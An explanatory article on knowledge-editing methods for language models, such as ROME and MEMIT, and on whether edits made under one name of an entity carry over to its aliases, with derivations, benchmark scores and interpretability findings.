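# Do edited facts carry over to an entity's other names? Knowledge editing as a test of shared entity representations

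## Facts, names and knowledge edits

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. A model that names the right president this year may name the wrong one next year, and large models are expensive to train. In *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) require a good edit to carry over to other questions with the same meaning and to leave the answers to unrelated questions unchanged.

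The first demand is hard to pin down because people and things have more than one name. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) discusses an edit that gives the musician Prince a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should now name Carminowe when asked for the siblings of Prince, and also when asked for the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name. But the edit only mentioned "Prince". If the model also names Carminowe when given the full name, something in the model carried the change across. If it doesn't, the edit may have changed only what the model associates with the name "Prince", rather than what it represents about the person.

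Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Prince, sibling, Tyka Nelson). An edit keeps the subject and relation and supplies a new object. The new object can replace the old one, as when an edit changes the capital of France from Paris to London, or it can be added to the existing objects. Prince can have several siblings, so an edit that adds one should keep Tyka Nelson. The edited name is the name used in the edit, and an alias is another name for the same entity. Alias transfer means that the edited model gives the new object when asked about the entity by an alias that the edit did not mention.

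The subject of a triple is an entity, but a language model receives only a string of text. Alias tests might help to settle whether anything inside the model corresponds to the entity that the string names.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

A transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one, called the hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters on which much of this research began, has 48. Each layer adds the outputs of two components, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), to each token's hidden state. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, which consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear step between them, works on each token separately. In GPT-style models, attention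 brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at each token of a name depends only on that token and the ones before it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested which of these hidden states a fact depends on. They used a technique called causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times. The normal run completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The second run adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. The third run keeps the noise but restores a single hidden state from the normal run. If the probability recovers, that state carried information that the answer depends on.

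Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 and the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention contributions separately, ten layers at a time. At that token, restoring the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention recovered only 1.6.

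*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses this result and similar traces in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to propose that recall has three steps. First, attention in the early layers gathers the tokens of a name into one vector at the name's last token. The MLPs in the next several layers then take in that vector and add facts about the subject to the hidden state. Later, attention at the end of the prompt reads out the fact needed to answer the question.

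Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. When they blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer dropped by up to 60%. They also translated the hidden state at the last subject token into vocabulary words. For "Iron Man" the top words included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark, none of which were in the prompt. By the upper layers, close to half of the top fifty words were plausible attributes of the subject, and switching off the early MLPs cut that share by about 88%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention update at the end of the prompt had the final answer as its top word.

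The two accounts disagree about where facts are stored. Meng and colleagues place them in the middle MLP layers. Geva and colleagues emphasize the earlier MLPs, and they found that attention heads often store subject-to-attribute mappings in their weights. They also cite Hase and colleagues (2023), who could change a fact by editing weights in a different place from where causal tracing had located it. So a successful edit at some layer is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact there.

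The accounts agree, though, that the vector that calls up facts forms at the last token of the name. For "Prince" that token is "Prince", while for "Prince Roger Nelson" it is "Nelson", where attention has brought in information from the two earlier words. Nothing in the architecture makes the two vectors alike. Training may have made them alike, or it may have taught the model to add the same facts to two rather different vectors.

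The last-token rule has exceptions. Meng and colleagues found in their traces that "Windows" was the decisive word in "Windows Media Player", and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". For Madame de Montesson, the predicted place of death seemed to depend mainly on the word "Madame".

### ROME, step by step

To test their account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method on it, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes only the second weight matrix, W, of one MLP. In GPT-2 XL, they chose the MLP in layer 18. The vector that enters W at the subject's last token is the key, and the vector that W returns is the value. On this view, W is a memory that maps keys for subjects to values that encode facts about them. An edit then has to make the key for Prince return a value from which the rest of the network produces the new sibling.

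ROME first computes the key, k*, by running the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and recording the vector that enters W at the last token. The words before a name alter this vector somewhat, so ROME puts a few random tokens in front of the name each time and averages the resulting vectors. Without these prefixes, the overall editing score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

ROME then finds the value, v*, before changing any weights. It uses gradient descent to search for a vector that, when substituted for the MLP's normal output at that token, makes the model complete the editing prompt with the new object. The search penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "Prince is a", so that the model continues to represent Prince as the same kind of thing. The vector v* represents the whole property, both relation and object. Relation words that come after the name don't affect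 k*, so the same altered value is present whether the question is about Prince's siblings or his mother, and the later layers have to distinguish between the two relations.

What remains is to write the pair into W. Many matrices would send k* to v*, and most of them would wreck other facts. ROME picks the one that disturbs the existing memory least. Let the columns of K be the keys already in use and the columns of V their values, and suppose that W is the best least-squares fit of WK to V. ROME looks for a matrix W′ that keeps W′K as close as possible to V while meeting the condition W′k* = v* exactly. The solution is

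W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

C is KKᵀ, the uncentred covariance matrix of ordinary keys. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 key vectors collected by running the model over Wikipedia articles.

Because W is the least-squares fit, WC = VKᵀ. Adding the condition on k* with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ, and multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives the update. Applying the new matrix to k* then gives W′k* = Wk* + Λ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*). This must equal v*, so Λ is the difference between the new value v* and the old value Wk*, divided by the scalar (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*.

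A toy case shows the role of C. Suppose that keys have only two coordinates, one that is large in nearly all text and one that is rarely active, so that C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. If k* = (1, 1), then C⁻¹k* = (0.01, 1), and the update responds a hundred times more strongly to the rare coordinate than to the common one. In effect, ROME associates the new fact with what is distinctive about the key for "Prince".

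The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so the edit is called "rank-one". For any other key k, the output shifts along the same direction Λ, scaled by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. The edit therefore affects an alias to the extent that the alias's key aligns with k* under the weighting C⁻¹.

Prince is an awkward example here because his full name begins with the edited name. Attention only runs backwards, so the model's state at the token "Prince" is the same whether or not "Roger Nelson" follows, and the edited matrix returns something close to v* there in both cases. If later tokens attend to that token, as seems to happen with "Windows" in "Windows Media Player", the model could give the new sibling for the full name without linking the two names. An alias that shares no words with the edited name is a cleaner test.

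Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at other layers and tokens, and edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, as causal tracing had suggested. They note that each edit works in only one direction, which matters for any claim about entities. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. ROME's algebra does not require a transformer, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same method to linear maps inside Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

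### Other ways to make an edit

Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME pick out certain weights and change them so that a subject's internal state yields a new object. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. It also takes its keys from the subject's last token, but spreads the change over several MLP layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT can edit a batch of facts at once because it drops ROME's exact condition W′k* = v* and instead minimises the squared error on the new facts together with the error on the old ones. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues got the right new answer in 96.7% of cases with MEMIT, against 21.0% with ROME applied one fact at a time.

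*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a projection to MEMIT's update. The projection removes nearly every component that would change the output for a large sample of ordinary keys, so the method no longer has to balance preserving old facts against adding new ones. With 2,000 edits made in sequence to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, the new fact took hold in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT.

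Fine-tuning, the simpler alternative, trains the model on the new statement by gradient descent until the new object becomes likely, with no separate key or value. In their comparisons, Meng and colleagues fine-tune a single MLP layer, and a constrained version also limits how much each weight can change.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell et al., 2021) introduced MEND, which starts from the same gradient as fine-tuning. Small auxiliary networks, trained beforehand on example edits, turn that gradient into a more targeted change to the weights. ROME, by contrast, derives its update from a theory of where the model stores facts.

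Some methods leave the original weights unchanged. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes and compares several. SERAC, for example, keeps its edits in an external memory, and a classifier estimates whether any stored edit applies to each question. If one does, a second model answers with the edit as part of its input. Otherwise, the original model answers.

T-Patcher corrects each mistake by adding one neuron to the last MLP layer, and that neuron should fire only when the mistake comes up. When Yao and colleagues tested it in GPT-J, every edit succeeded on one of their two datasets, but only 8.4% of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

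In-context editing is the simplest method. The user states the new fact in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples. This changes no keys or values, so any link between "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" has to come from how the model processes the prompt.

### What the standard scores measure

Most editing papers report three scores. Efficacy (Yao and colleagues call it reliability) is the share of edits after which the model answers the editing prompt with the new object. The paraphrase score, or generalization, measures the same thing for reworded prompts. Specificity, or locality, is the share of questions outside the edit whose answers stay the same.

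One record in CounterFact, the dataset of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The edit uses the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and one of the two paraphrases is "Gazi University is headquartered in". To test specificity, the record also has ten prompts about other organisations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, whose locations should not change. These are a stricter test than random facts, because an edit that spills over is likely to affect similar subjects first.

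On 7,500 such records with GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues obtained the following scores, in per cent:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity (neighbours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME is the only method here that does well in all three columns. However, CounterFact's criterion for success is fairly easy to meet, since the new object only has to become more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else. The size of the margin is more informative. With ROME, the new object led the old by 97.9 percentage points on the editing prompt and by 62.7 on paraphrases. The older question-answering benchmark zsRE is stricter because the new object must be the model's top prediction.

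None of these scores covers aliases. Meng and colleagues made each paraphrase by putting the same name into another template for the same relation, so every reworded prompt contains the string "Gazi University". The free-text prompts, which are meant to draw the fact out indirectly, also contain it ("Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by").

With ROME, this makes things easy because the edited matrix still receives a vector close to k* and returns something close to v*. In "Gazi University is headquartered in", all the new wording comes after the name, where it cannot alter the key at "University". In the other paraphrase, a few words come before the name, but ROME averaged its key over random prefixes to cope with that. A high paraphrase score therefore shows that the new value works with several wordings of the relation. Under the university's Turkish name, Gazi Üniversitesi,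 the key forms at a different token, and the paraphrase score does not measure how close that key is to k*.

Specificity doesn't test an entity's other names either, because its neighbours are different entities, which the edit should leave unchanged. A model that kept a separate set of facts for each of an entity's names could score 100% in all three columns. Yao and colleagues observed that most rephrased test sentences reword the relation but keep the subject. They added a test that replaces the subject with an alias or synonym, and Cohen and colleagues included such a test in their benchmark, RippleEdits.

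## What alias transfer could show about internal representations

Before any edit, a model usually gives the same answer under both names of a famous person. It could answer "Missouri" when asked for the birthplace of either Mark Twain or Samuel Clemens because both names lead to one internal state, or because its training text gave the birthplace under each name so often that it learned the fact twice. An edit that changes Mark Twain's birthplace to Dublin, without mentioning Samuel Clemens, can help tell these cases apart.

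### Three hypotheses and their predictions

If the representation is shared, "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" lead to the same internal state, from which the model retrieves facts about the man. If the representations are linked, each name has its own internal state, and a stored fact that Clemens was Twain connects them. If they are separate, each name has its own state and its own copies of the facts, with no working connection between the two.

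If both names share a representation, the edit should transfer to the alias, since there is only one state to edit. If the representations are separate, the model should still answer "Missouri" for Clemens, because the edit didn't change that copy of the fact. If they are linked, the result is harder to predict. To answer a direct question about Clemens, the model would have to follow the link to Twain and then look up the birthplace in one pass through its layers. It might do this for some pairs of names but not others.

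Researchers can also run the test in reverse, by editing the fact under "Samuel Clemens" and asking about Mark Twain. If the two names share a representation, the edit should transfer equally well in both directions. If they are connected by a link instead, transfer might depend on the direction, because the link is itself a stored fact, and stored facts can be one-way, as Meng and colleagues found with the Space Needle. For example, a model trained on many instances of "Samuel Clemens, better known as Mark Twain" might retrieve Twain from Clemens more easily than Clemens from Twain.

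Another variation lets the model reason step by step before it answers. It can then write "Samuel Clemens was Mark Twain", which puts the edited name into the text, so the edit applies as usual. If the model has linked representations but fails the direct question, reasoning should therefore help a lot. It shouldn't help if the representations are separate, because the model hasn't stored the fact that both names refer to the same person.

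| Hypothesis | Edit under one name, ask under the other | Same test in reverse | Step-by-step reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | New object | New object | Little to gain |
| Linked | New object only if the model follows the link in one pass | May differ from the first direction | Transfer should rise |
| Separate | Old object | Old object | No gain |

On the direct question alone, then, linked and separate representations can look the same.

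Philosophers have a similar distinction for human thinkers. A mental file is a store of information that someone keeps about one thing, and a person can have two files on the same thing without knowing it. Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science of the Mind*, retell Saul Kripke's case of Pierre, who hears in France that "Londres" is pretty, later moves to a run-down part of a city called "London", and comes to believe that London is ugly. He has two unconnected files on one city. If he learned the truth, he could merge them, or keep both and note that they concern the same place. This fits Gottlob Frege's observation that "a = b" can be news while "a = a" cannot, since "Londres is London" is informative only to someone who has two files. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, consider whether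 the mental-files framework can be applied to neural networks. Oved and colleagues would object that language models don't represent anything, because the models don't treat their text as coming from a world outside them. The three hypotheses above make the same predictions whether or not anything in the model is "about" Mark Twain in a philosopher's sense, because they concern which internal states affect which answers.

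### How much of an edit reaches an alias

For ROME, the size of the change at an alias follows directly from the update formula. Let k′ be the key that forms at the alias's last token. The edit adds Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk′ to the matrix's output for this key. Since C is symmetric, substituting for Λ gives

W′k′ − Wk′ = [(k*ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)] (v* − Wk*).

The last factor, v* − Wk*, is the whole change the edit makes at the edited name. The ratio in square brackets is the fraction of that change that also reaches the alias. If the two keys are identical, the fraction is 1 and the matrix returns exactly v* for both.

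Suppose that keys have two coordinates, that C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and that k* = (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), and the denominator k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is 1.25. For an alias with the key k′ = (1, 0), the numerator is 0.25, so the fraction is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The fraction is small because the alias shares only the coordinate that is large in ordinary text, and C⁻¹ gives that coordinate less weight. An alias with the key (0, 1) shares the more distinctive coordinate, and its fraction is 0.8. For the key (1, −1), the fraction is −0.6, so the edit pushes the matrix's output in the opposite direction.

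Without C, the same ratio for k′ = (1, 0) would be k*ᵀk′ / k*ᵀk* = 1/2 = 0.5. One step of plain gradient descent on W would give this ratio if it used only the gradient at the edited name's last token. So two methods could edit the same matrix in the same model and transfer different fractions of the change to the alias, in this case a half and a fifth. When MEMIT edits a single fact, it gives the same fraction as ROME within any one layer, though the keys in its later layers are already affected by the changes to earlier layers.

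Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same fraction in *Knowledge in Superposition*, while studying why models deteriorate after many edits. They interpreted it as comparing the two keys after "whitening", which rescales the space so that ordinary keys vary equally in every direction. For all pairs among 128 CounterFact records in each of several models, most values were close to 0, with a long tail of larger ones, and they clustered more tightly around 0 in larger models. An unrelated name therefore usually receives almost none of an edit. Aliases do not reliably receive much more. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a normalised similarity of this kind was generally below 0.4 for rephrased subjects.

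The fraction also depends on which name carries the edit. If the edit in the example is made under k′ = (1, 0) and the question uses k* = (1, 1), the numerator is still 0.25, but the denominator is now k′ᵀC⁻¹k′, which is also 0.25, so the fraction is 1. With the same two keys, a fifth of the change carries over in one direction and all of it in the other, because one key is longer after whitening. Real models show milder differences of this kind. For "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky", two different people, Hu and colleagues report 0.98 in one direction and 0.87 in the other at the lowest layer of GPT-2 Small. One-way transfer is therefore weaker support for linked representations than the table might suggest. Running the test in both directions is still worthwhile, because the fraction can be 1 both ways only if the keys are identical.

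ROME's original code departs slightly from the formula because, as Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) noticed in *Rebuilding ROME*, it mixes two keys for the edited name: k*, the average over random prefixes, and k°, the key of the prompt without a prefix. The denominator in the code is k*ᵀC⁻¹k°, so the fraction measures the alias against k° rather than k*. The two keys are usually similar enough that this matters little, but when they aren't, the denominator can come close to zero, and the edit then has an enormous effect on other keys. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found an average denominator of 0.04 for the edits that broke GPT-2 XL, compared with 9.60 for normal edits. After the worst of these edits, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from about 69 to about 26,000. Gupta and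 colleagues' corrected version, r-ROME, uses k* throughout, so the derivation above applies to it exactly.

None of this gives the share of aliases for which a model will answer correctly. If the later layers were linear, it would be easy to work out the answer from an alias's fraction. For example, if the old object leads the new one by 2 logits before the edit (logits are the scores that the model turns into probabilities) and the new object leads by 6 afterwards, the edit has shifted the difference by 8. An alias with a fraction of 0.2 would get a shift of 1.6, so if the old object also led by 2 there, it would still lead after the edit. With a fraction of 0.3, the shift would be 2.4 and the answer would change to the new object.

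Yan and colleagues generalize this reasoning into two conditions. The key for every other form of the subject must have a whitened similarity to k* above a lower bound, and the similarity for every unrelated key must stay below an upper bound. Both bounds fall as the new value gets larger, so a larger value can make the edit carry over to aliases with less similar keys, but it also raises the risk of changing unrelated subjects. Yan and colleagues derive these bounds by assuming that the edited layer feeds the output through a single attention layer, which they acknowledge simplifies a real model.

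The later layers of a real transformer are nonlinear, and ROME searched for v* with the rest of the hidden state fixed to that of "Mark Twain". The same change may therefore have a different effect when the matrix adds part of it to the state for "Samuel Clemens". A fraction of 0.2 could be enough for one alias and far too little for another.

### Names that come together too late

In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits layer 18 of 48, and the edit affects two names in the same way only if their keys are already similar at that layer. The model might turn "Samuel Clemens" into much the same state as "Mark Twain", but only by layer 25. The keys would still differ at layer 18, so the edit would add little to the state for Clemens, and by layer 25 only the state for Twain would carry the new birthplace. The model would then fail the alias test, even though it gave the two names similar states before the edit.

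Whether this model has a shared representation depends on where it retrieves its facts. If it retrieves the birthplace after layer 25, from the state that both names lead to, then the representation is shared and the edit was made at too early a layer to show it. But the two states might instead be similar at layer 25 because earlier layers added the same facts to each from separate copies. Comparing hidden states in the unedited model cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the states would be similar in either case.

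One remedy is to move the edit to a later layer and see whether alias transfer improves. An improvement would suggest that the names' representations converge between the two layers. But ROME's edits generalize best at around layer 18, even to rewordings that keep the edited name, so a later edit might fail to transfer to the alias only because late edits generalize poorly.

Step-by-step reasoning would help a late-converging model in the same way as one with linked representations. Once the model has written "Mark Twain", the right key forms at layer 18, so it no longer matters that the state for "Samuel Clemens" forms too late. If reasoning improves alias transfer, that is good evidence that something connects the names, but it doesn't show that the connection is a stored link between two states.

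An edit can also fail when the prompt uses the edited name. Nearly all the edits that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in Yang and colleagues' study had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. In those models, the hidden state of the first token is very different from that of the same word later in a text. When Yang and colleagues used the averaged key throughout, the models no longer broke, but most of these edits had no effect. GPT-2 XL gave the new object for only 5.19% of them, and GPT-J for 30.59%. When they added a few random words in front of the prompt, both figures rose to 100%.

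A mismatch between keys is enough to explain GPT-2 XL's failure, so there is little reason to conclude that the model has one representation of a subject for the beginning of a text and an unconnected one for everywhere else. The same mismatch could spoil an alias test whenever the alias is a single word that opens the prompt, and a researcher who saw only the score might mistake the failure for evidence of separate representations. Llama 2 and some other models avoid the problem because their tokenizers place a special token before the first word.

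The old object can also survive an edit. Yan and colleagues point out that ROME adds a new value to the matrix without erasing the old ones, so the new value has to outweigh them. It does under the edited name, but the old value may still outweigh it under an alias that receives a fifth of the change. A model that answers "Missouri" for Clemens therefore need not have a second, independent copy of the fact.

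### Keys that are alike for other reasons

The fraction compares two vectors, which can be alike for reasons unrelated to who or what the names refer to. Hu and colleagues list the pairs of records with the highest fractions at layer 0, the lowest layer of each model. In GPT-J, Mayakovsky and Bukovsky score 1.00, as do "Pierre Trabaud" and "Patrick Rambaud", and "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1", which come from rival companies. After seven such pairs, the next value is 0.13.

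The two names in each pair end in the same letters or digits, which probably explains the scores better than Hu and colleagues' suggestion that the subjects are closely related (Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, for example, are both native speakers of Russian). GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel within a layer, so at layer 0 the MLP processes the last token before attention has added information from earlier ones. If two names end in the same token, their keys at that layer are identical and the fraction must be 1, whatever the names refer to. "Kingdom of Afghanistan" and "Afghanistan", which are close to being aliases, also score 1.00, so the fraction at this layer does not separate near-aliases from two Russian writers whose surnames end alike.

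Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT normally change layers above layer 0, where attention has mixed earlier words into the last token's state, so exact matches of this kind should be rarer. But shared words could still have an effect. "Samuel Langhorne Clemens" and "Samuel Clemens" have the same first and last words, and attention mixes much the same information into the last token's state for both. An edit could therefore carry over between them even if the model had never learned that they name the same man. The edit might also make the model give Dublin as the birthplace of an unrelated man named Samuel Clemens.

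Two subjects can also have similar keys because they are the same kind of thing. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys close to those of CounterFact subjects, excluding passages that ended in the subject's own token. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about basketball that ended in "Kobe", apparently because Kobe Bryant played the same sport and appears in similar articles. An entity's aliases also appear in similar articles. If "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" have similar keys only because both occur near "American", "novelist" and "Mississippi", an edit to one will partly carry over to the other, and perhaps to other American novelists.

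So a single score under an alias, high or low, is compatible with all three hypotheses, but it becomes more informative alongside other results. If the new birthplace appears under an alias that shares no words with the edited name, while other novelists keep their old birthplaces, then word overlap, general similarity and separate representations all become poor explanations. If the edit doesn't transfer for direct questions but does once the model can reason, something connects the names, either a stored link or a state that both names reach only after the point where the edit applies. Separate representations become the more likely explanation if the model knew the old fact under both names and the edit still doesn't transfer, whichever name is edited, even when the model can reason. Even then, the editing method may be what prevented the transfer.

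## The case that different names lead to one shared representation

On the shared view, a name matters only in the early layers of the network. These layers combine the tokens of "Samuel Clemens" into a state that represents the man, and they turn "Mark Twain" into the same state. The middle layers then use that state to supply facts about him, so an edit to those layers would apply to both names.

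Storage is one reason to expect a model to use one representation for all of an entity's names. The famous subjects in RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, have on average about 115 facts each in Wikidata (a public database of facts) and between four and five aliases. A model that stored every fact under every name would need around 650 entries for such a subject, whereas a model that first mapped each alias to a shared state would need about 120. Saving space isn't a training objective, but a model with limited parameters can learn more if it doesn't store each fact five or six times. Sharing would also let it answer questions about Clemens when its training text gave the answers only under the name Twain.

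### The alias test in RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues test each edit by six criteria. For the edit that gives Prince a sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, they are:

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical Generalization | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
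| Subject Aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation Specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The Subject Aliasing questions insert each alias that Wikidata lists for the subject into the relation's usual template, such as "The date of birth of … is". In a manual check of 200 questions of all six kinds, every question made sense and 98.5% were grammatical. The few ungrammatical ones contained names in languages other than English.

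The edits come in three sets. RECENT has 2,000 true facts that changed in Wikidata over 250 days after July 2022, to imitate the updates that an out-of-date model needs. RANDOM has 1,000 false facts about entities that range from obscure to well known. POPULAR has 1,000 false facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the thousand most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022. The abstract gives a total of 5,000 edits, but these sets add up to 4,000, and *SAKE* (2025), which reuses POPULAR, reports only 885 edits in it. Each edit has on average 1.8 alias questions in RECENT, 1.3 in RANDOM and 4.7 in POPULAR, for a total of about 9,600, nearly half of them about the famous subjects in POPULAR.

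Cohen and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They also tried MEMIT on the first two models and MEND on GPT-2 XL. They scored only edits that had taken hold and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The alias scores, in per cent, were:

| Model and editor | RECENT | RANDOM | POPULAR |
|---|---|---|---|
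| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 86.8 | 94.9 | 100 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 92.9 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 87.1 | 91.3 | 100 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 90.3 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 88.4 | 95.6 | 100 |
| LLaMA, ROME | 93.6 | 96.0 | 100 |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 98.9 | 100 | 100 |

In-context editing, with a prompt that began "Imagine that", scored 100% on all three sets with GPT-NeoX, LLaMA and GPT-3. The models could have copied the new object from the prompt, so these scores are weaker evidence of a shared representation than they seem.

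Most of the other scores were much lower. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL on POPULAR, for example, the model passed every alias question but scored only 5.7% on Logical Generalization and 18.5% on Relation Specificity. The shared view can explain this contrast. To pass the Logical Generalization test, the model has to give a new answer about Carminowe, whose state the edit didn't target. Compositionality I requires it to find the new sibling and then look up his profession. An alias question requires nothing extra if both names lead to the state the edit attached to.

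If an entity's names were linked rather than sharing one representation, a question that used an alias would require an extra step, from the alias to the edited name. Questions with an extra step often failed in the same experiments. When questions described the subject, as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" describes Prince, the three weight-editing methods scored between 5.4% and 69.4%. This is only modest evidence against linked representations, because it may be much easier for a model to get from one name to another than from a company to its founder.

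The shared view also suggests that transfer should be best for famous subjects, since a model can only bring together names it has learned. The POPULAR scores fit this prediction, but the RECENT and RANDOM scores don't. RECENT subjects are better known than RANDOM ones, by both page views and links from other Wikipedia pages, yet all seven combinations scored higher on RANDOM. Something besides fame affects the scores, perhaps the difference between adding new true facts and replacing old facts with false ones.

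RippleEdits also has no questions about other subjects, because CounterFact and similar datasets already cover them. An edit that made Carminowe a sibling of every musician would still get a perfect alias score. This seems unlikely for ROME on GPT-2 XL, because ROME's specificity score on CounterFact was close to the unedited model's. It is more plausible for MEND, which scored far lower.

### Later runs of the alias test

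The models in that experiment date from 2019 to 2023. Since then, several papers on new editing methods have used RippleEdits, mostly the POPULAR set. In *SWEA* (2024), MEMIT's alias score was 100% on GPT-J and 96% on Llama 2. The paper's own method scored 100% and 81% on the same two models.

The second pair of scores is hard to reconcile with the shared view. SWEA (subject word embedding altering) changes the vectors that represent the subject's words at the network's input, and it isn't obvious how such an edit could affect an alias made up of different words. The score on GPT-J may be perfect because many of the aliases in POPULAR repeat a word of the edited name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" does. If so, shared words may also explain some of the success in the earlier experiment.

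*SUIT* (2025) tests 100 edits from POPULAR, one at a time. AlphaEdit and the paper's own method both scored 100% on aliases, while MEMIT scored 13.1%. MEMIT's problems were not confined to aliases, since it also scored 7.4% on Preservation, where the questions use the edited name and the other two methods scored 100%. Its low alias score is therefore weak evidence for separate representations.

MEMIT's alias score on Llama 2 was 96%, so high scores are not limited to the models Cohen and colleagues used. However, the reruns use the same questions, so any weakness in Wikidata's aliases affects them too, and none of them uses a current frontier model.

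### Whether the names converge inside the network

All of these scores are based on a model's answers. If the shared view is right, the model's hidden states for an entity's different names should also converge, early enough for an edit to affect all of them. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested something close to this in GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

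They took about 160,000 sentences in which human-readable labels identify the entity behind each name, and recorded the hidden state at the name's last token. Because the model can't attend to later tokens, they gave it each sentence twice in a row and recorded the state at the name's second occurrence, which could draw on the whole sentence. They then checked whether the states for each entity formed a separate cluster.

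The score combines purity and inverse purity, which resemble precision and recall. Suppose the data has ten mentions of Joe Biden, and the cluster around their average contains twelve mentions, nine of them of Biden. Purity is 9/12, or 0.75, because three of the twelve mentions are of other entities. Inverse purity is 9/10, or 0.9, because the cluster leaves out one of the ten mentions of Biden. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.82. If a model represented each name separately, inverse purity would be low for an entity with many names. A model that mixed mentions of Joe Biden and Barack Obama together would have low purity for both.

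Distances can be misleading in spaces with thousands of dimensions, where even random vectors, which contain no information about entities, came close to a perfect score. Sakata and colleagues therefore reduced the states to 20 dimensions, where random vectors scored almost zero. Llama 2 7B still had an F1 score of 0.90, only 3% lower than with all 4,096 dimensions.

They treated two difficulties separately. One name can refer to several entities, as "Georgia" refers to a country and to an American state. Across different levels of this ambiguity, the best layer of each model scored between 0.8 and 0.9. The second difficulty, which matters more here, is that one entity can have several names. Sakata and colleagues measured how different an entity's names look by averaging the following quantity over all pairs of them:

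L(m₁, m₂) / max(|m₁|, |m₂|)

L is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, and |m| is the length of a name. Turning "Prince" into "Prince Roger Nelson" takes 13 insertions, and the longer name has 19 characters, so the pair's variation is 13/19, or 0.68. For "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens", it is 11/14, or 0.79. Across different levels of variation, the five models scored between 0.66 and 0.8, well above vectors that reflect only the wording of the name.

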